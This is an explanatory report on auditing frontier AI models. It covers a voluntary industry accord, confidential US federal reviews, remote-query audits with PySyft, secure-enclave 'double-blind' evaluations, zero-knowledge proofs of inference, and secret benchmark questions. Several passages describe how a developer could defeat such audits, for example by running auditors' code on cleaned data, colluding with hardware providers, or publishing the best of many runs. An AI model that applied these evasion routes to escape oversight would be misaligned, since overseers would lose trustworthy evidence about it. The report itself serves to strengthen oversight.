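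The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding". It allows that its steps might later become law. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) collected reactions. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced innovation with regulation. His colleague Robin Jia doubted it was wise to trust self-policing so much after the companies' recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only robust liability and regulation, along with an end to the race between developers, would reduce the risks.

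Desai (2026) makes the most specific criticism in *Schellman CEO*, objecting that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both meet the commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap is real, because a company could hire the firm that designed its controls, give it a narrow brief and still claim to have met the commitment.

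The accord's four layers also leave out most of what a second auditor would need. The external auditor's report goes to the company's own board committee, and no step provides it to the public or another auditor. Even AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, requires more disclosure than the accord does.

In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies may therefore choose their auditors before settling the standards the auditors will apply. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

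### Federal reviews under confidential rules

The US government also reviews frontier models itself, under a voluntary framework that Trump ordered on 2 June 2026. Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and arranged to brief companies. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not comment on whether it would publish the document.

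On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. Secrecy about the review procedure is harder to defend than secrecy about a model's dangerous abilities, because a second reviewer who does not know which tests the government runs, or what counts as passing, cannot repeat the review even with full access to the model.

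Congress could give audits a stronger legal basis. A discussion draft from June, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), includes a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. It also has provisions on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's body for testing AI models. The draft is not law, so it gives auditors no rights yet.

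Congress and the states could use Article 40 as a model for letting researchers recheck an audit. An Illinois researcher who doubted an audit could apply to a public authority, which would verify the researcher's credentials, hear the developer's objections and decide how to provide the evidence safely. The developer would still be protected against leaks but could no longer choose who examines the evidence. The legislature would also have to require developers to preserve that evidence, since the European procedure does not guarantee that a second team will find the same data.

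## Technical ways to audit without seeing the data or the model

A regulator that orders a company to share its evidence with researchers still has to decide how the researchers can use it without leaking it. Several newer methods let an auditor get an answer without seeing the data or the model behind it. These methods differ in how easily a second auditor can check that answer.

### Sending a question to hidden data

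In a remote query, the data stay on the owner's server and the auditor sends code to them. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, built a program called PySyft for this purpose. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes the procedure:

1. The owner loads the real data onto its server, along with mock data, which are invented records in the same format.
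2. The auditor downloads the mock data and uses them to write and test the analysis code.
3. The auditor submits the code, and the owner reads it.
4. If the owner approves, the server runs the code on the real data.
5. The auditor downloads the answer.

To check the 3% figure, an auditor could submit code that counts the lies in 1,000 saved conversations, and would get back 30. A second auditor who submitted the same code would also get 30, as long as the owner had kept the conversations and approved the request again. OpenSAFELY runs researchers' code on patients' records in a similar way. But with an AI system, the owner is usually the company being audited, so that company decides which questions outsiders may ask about it.

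An ordinary API also returns answers without exposing the data or model behind them, but it supports only the kinds of questions the company's engineers planned for. A remote query lets the auditor propose any analysis that the mock data allow.

### Dailymotion's recommendations

In 2023 OpenMined tested PySyft with the Christchurch Call, a group of governments, online services and civil society organisations formed after the 2019 terrorist attack on two mosques in New Zealand. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes one analysis at Dailymotion, a French video platform. The data listed each video's title and tags and how strongly Dailymotion's algorithm recommended it. The researchers compared the strength of the recommendations with scores for how suggestive the videos were, and found that the algorithm did not disproportionately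 promote highly suggestive ones.

Four outside researchers sent queries to Dailymotion and LinkedIn during the pilot, according to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study published on the UK government's website. PySyft added noise to the answers for differential privacy, and each company capped how much the answers could reveal in total. The case study does not give the number of videos analyzed.

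Beers and Toner say the method avoided an extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the data. But anyone who wants to check the finding needs Dailymotion to approve the code again and to have kept the same data. Readers also cannot tell which other questions the company would have refused.

### Searching a private training set

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, worked with OpenMined to let an outside evaluator query training data remotely. EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents, and the evaluator searched them for mentions of three biological agents without reading the documents. The agents were fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens. Most of the documents were ordinary web text, but the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) had supplied a non-public set with many references to the agents.

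The evaluator's code used a standard search method that ranks a document highly if it contains a search term often and few other documents contain that term. EleutherAI knew which documents the search should find, so it could measure how well the search worked.

| Search term | Share of flagged documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents that the search found |
|---|---|---|
| Subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
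| Influenza | 21% | 57% |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |

For RSV, about eight in nine flagged documents were false alarms, and the search still missed 40% of the relevant ones. That was good enough for the team's question, which was whether the data contained the agents at all. In a real audit, nobody outside the company would know which documents to look for, and a search that returned nothing could have failed. EleutherAI therefore advises evaluators to measure a search's accuracy on other data before they send the search.

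The code is public, so anyone can run it on their own documents, but reproducing the exact figures requires the non-public documents, and therefore EleutherAI's cooperation. EleutherAI acknowledges that evaluators need better assurance that the data owner ran the evaluators' code as written and on the promised data. A dishonest owner could run the code on a cleaned copy of the data, and a second auditor would get the same false answer.

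### Secure hardware

A secure enclave addresses part of this problem. It is a protected area of a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the company that owns the computer cannot read it. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program it is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how this lets two parties use secrets that neither will show the other:

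1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. As the enclave starts, it calculates a fingerprint of each layer of software. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the original.
3. The chip signs the fingerprints, together with a random number from the auditor that proves the statement is new.
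4. The auditor and the developer compare the fingerprints with those of software they have already inspected.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends in the model and the auditor sends in the questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

When the code is also secret, the developer can hide parts of it, and the system checks that those parts use only approved mathematical functions that cannot send data out.

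Someone could still defeat the enclave by exploiting a flaw in it, as could the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer if they colluded. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes running safety benchmarks this way, acknowledges the dependence on hardware companies and cites research on practical attacks against such chips.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

In the first trial, in 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute ran a biology test in an enclave, using an open model that Anthropic supplied as a stand-in for its own, according to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and Trask and colleagues report that the test used five rows of a public dataset. It took less than two hours once the model and data were in the enclave. Five rows reveal almost nothing about a model, but the trial showed that each side could approve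 or block every calculation. Anyone who knows which rows the team used can repeat the test on an ordinary computer.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the 2024 trial did not reach the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets. A second pilot, for which Google DeepMind supplied the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, came much closer. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced it on Google DeepMind's behalf in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*.

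The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with hidden questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. MLCommons, the consortium that maintains AILuminate, had never run these questions on any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested the model with its own secret questions about harmful content in Singapore. Neither evaluator saw the model's weights, and the enclave was designed to keep Google from seeing the questions or answers.

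AVERI still had to trust Google more than the word "double-blind" suggests. Google's software for running Gemini included proprietary code that AVERI could not fully inspect, and rewriting it would have been too much work for the pilot. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation. The test ran on Google's cloud, so the company being audited was also the cloud operator, which an enclave is supposed to guard against. Trask and colleagues disclose these problems, and AVERI knew it could not inspect all the code when it accepted the arrangement.

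The enclave probably protected against an accidental leak much better than a contract would have, but the pilot is weaker evidence that the enclave would stop a determined developer. Trask and colleagues report neither the number of questions nor Gemini's score, so a second team has no published result to reproduce. Another evaluator could reuse the questions on the same model if they did stay secret and MLCommons and Google agreed.

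### What the signed statement covers

The chip's signature covers the software. To cover the rest of an audit, the program must also take fingerprints of the model and the test questions as it loads them, and sign these along with the result. The statement then has clear limits:

| What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|
| Which program ran | Whether the program measures lying sensibly |
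| Which model the program tested | Whether customers are using the same model |
| Which questions the program asked | Whether they were good questions |
| The result that the program produced | Whether someone ran the test 20 times and published the best result |

An evaluator can also publish the fingerprint of its questions before the test, which commits it to those questions without revealing them. The usual formula is c = H(r, x), where x is the set of questions, r is a long random number and H is the function that calculates the fingerprint c. The random number stops a developer from checking guesses about the questions against the fingerprint.

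### Two auditors with different scores

Suppose an evaluator commits to 1,000 questions in January and gives them to two auditors. Each tests the same developer's model in an enclave. The first counts 30 lies and the second counts 52. Their signed records look like this, with each fingerprint shortened to four characters:

| | First auditor | Second auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 7c1e | 7c1e |
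| Program, including the scoring rule | 90ab | 90ab |
| Settings and hidden instructions | e61a | e61a |
| Model weights | 3f2d | b805 |
| Lies | 30 | 52 |

Only the model changed, so the auditors have no reason to argue about the questions or the scoring. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time. The fingerprints do not show how much the model changed, since altering a single weight would also produce a completely different string. The auditors could ask the developer to reload the first version and repeat the test several times on both versions to find out whether the new one lies more.

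If the program's fingerprints differed but the model's matched, each auditor could rescore the other's saved answers to check for a different scoring rule without running new queries. If every fingerprint matched, the auditors would first check whether chance could explain the gap between their results. A gap too large for chance would point to something outside the record. In the Gemini pilot, for example, AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them themselves, so the fingerprints would not show whether a second evaluator had graded more strictly.

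### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs or requiring the auditor to trust a chip. The developer first makes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, then runs the model and produces the proof. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment without receiving the weights.

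The method turns the calculation into polynomials (expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1) and compares them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d can have the same value at no more than d points, so if a verifier picks one of N possible points at random, a false calculation passes with probability at most d/N. If d is one million and N is 2¹²⁴, that probability is less than one in 10³¹. The method also uses other random values to hide the model's weights.

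*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs about a model's outputs, proofs that a developer carried out each step of training, and proofs of particular properties of the training, such as that the developer added the noise differential privacy requires. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a more flexible system called ZkAudit. The developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request other calculations on the same data and weights, each with its own proof.

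*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closest to proving an audit score. It proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor supplies. However, the inputs are public, so the developer learns the questions. An enclave can protect both the questions and the model.

Such proofs could be especially useful after a developer withdraws a model. An outsider could still confirm that the published score came from the committed weights, even if nobody could run the model again. But the proof would not let the outsider test the model on new questions.

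### What proofs cost

In April, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) described these proofs as computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November, two systems could produce them for models of that size or larger. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider prove that a committed model produced a response. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents a system for openly available models and compares it with FlashProve.

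| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters |
| Time to prove, compared with running the model | About 71 to 93 times as long | 41 to 50 times as long |
| Size of a proof | About 19 megabytes | About 111 to 500 megabytes |
| What a proof covers by default | The next token after a passage of text | The whole reply |
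| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The FlashProve times come from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar range of 70 to 95. The overheads for FlashProve and Sable are relative to different baselines, so the table does not show that Sable is faster.

Proving every reply to customers would be slow and expensive, but an audit involves far fewer replies. Sable takes 92.5 seconds and about 6.4 cents to prove a request of 4,096 tokens. Proving 1,000 such requests for the 3% example would take about 26 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $64. A second auditor could check all the proofs in a little over five hours on one processor core.

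Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle for Sable than price. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs, enough for only 19 audits of 1,000 questions, would expose the weights completely. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it checks only one token, so it suits questions with one-word answers better than long conversations.

Both systems also prove results about a slightly different model from the one a company normally runs. Ordinary models use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary a little from run to run, so the systems convert them to exact whole-number versions. Solberg reports that FlashProve's converted model chose a different next token from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. For Sable's main model, the figure was almost 14%. A proved lie rate of 3% would therefore apply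 only to the converted model, and the original could lie more or less often.

Provable inference could eventually fill one of the gaps that attestation leaves. If the proofs for the audit and for the replies customers receive refer to the same committed model, customers know that they are using the model the auditor tested. Anthropic is cautious about how close this is, describing the work as "intermediate progress" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

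Checking random parts of a calculation is cheaper than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) follows one random path back through the network and checks each step. If a share σ of the work is wrong and the verifier checks k random pieces, the chance of catching at least one error is

1 − (1 − σ)^k

If 10% of the work is wrong, 20 random checks have an 88% chance of finding at least one error. Song's system applies the same idea to commercial models without changing how they run. It is designed to catch companies that save money by substituting a cheaper model. Its default settings can accept a response in which almost half of the tokens break the rules, which is too lenient for a safety audit because changing one word can turn a lie into a true answer.

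### Secret test questions

Developers train models on so much text that a published test can easily end up in it. Trask and colleagues cite one study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. Another found that leaks raise scores more for larger models. An evaluator who sends secret questions through a company's API must trust the company not to keep them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* argued in 2025 that existing methods did too little to protect evaluators from this risk.

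Keeping the questions secret prevents leaks but also stops outsiders from finding mistakes in them. A question may have the wrong answer in the key, or be so confusing that an honest model appears to lie. Even a well-made test has limits, and MLCommons warns that a good AILuminate score means only that the test did not identify critical weaknesses. It also warns that results can vary considerably with the choice of questions.

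Secrecy also does not stop a developer from choosing which result to publish. Trask and colleagues cite a leading developer that tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and published the top score. If 27 models each answered 1,000 secret questions and each had a true lying rate of 3%, chance alone would bring the lowest measured rate down to about 2%. Evaluators can prevent this by publishing every run, or at least the number of runs.

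As a compromise, AILuminate lets outsiders examine practice questions while the real test stays hidden. This helps only if the two sets of questions are similar. An evaluator could also publish the real questions after retiring them, so anyone could check whether they match the fingerprint taken before the test.

A critic who cannot wait that long could inspect a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. If the evaluator fingerprinted each question separately at the start, the critic could check that nobody had replaced the faulty ones. If 5% of the whole set were faulty, a sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one faulty question.

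### Is privacy still a reason to refuse?

OpenMined concluded from its 2023 pilot that privacy, security and intellectual property were "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight, according to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*. The same case study said that PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. Beers and Toner's more modest claim, that companies can no longer use these concerns as "conclusive excuses", is easier to defend, because a company that refuses to let anyone count the lies in its logs should now have to explain why a remote query would not work.

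The pilots do not support the stronger claim. The Gemini test ran a small commercial model on one graphics processor. The largest models need many, and nobody has yet shown that the method works across a cluster. The method adds less than 5% to the computation, but Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. A second auditor with new code would have to repeat much of that work.

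Remote queries and zero-knowledge proofs protect the inputs to a calculation but reveal its result, so they help most when the company is willing to publish that result. Sometimes the result itself is confidential. Anthropic, for example, removed evidence from METR's assessment because the findings could help competitors, and either method would have revealed the same findings.

The company also still has to agree. Beers and Toner note that in OpenMined's deployments up to then, owners could approve or reject every question. They want legislation for cases where an owner refuses important research, and point to a US proposal, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, under which the National Science Foundation would vet projects and social media companies would have to provide the data. Remote queries could make such a law easier to accept, since companies would not have to hand over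 copies of their data.

Open-ended investigation is harder to do with these methods. An auditor who wants a count can write the code in advance, but the investigators at OpenAI learned what to look for by reading transcripts. With remote queries, they would have needed OpenAI's approval for each new question that came up, and could not have browsed the surrounding text. EleutherAI suggests that developers could release small samples of the hidden documents so that evaluators can see what their searches missed. An investigator could also use these samples to decide what to ask next, although the developer would have to trust the investigator with their contents.
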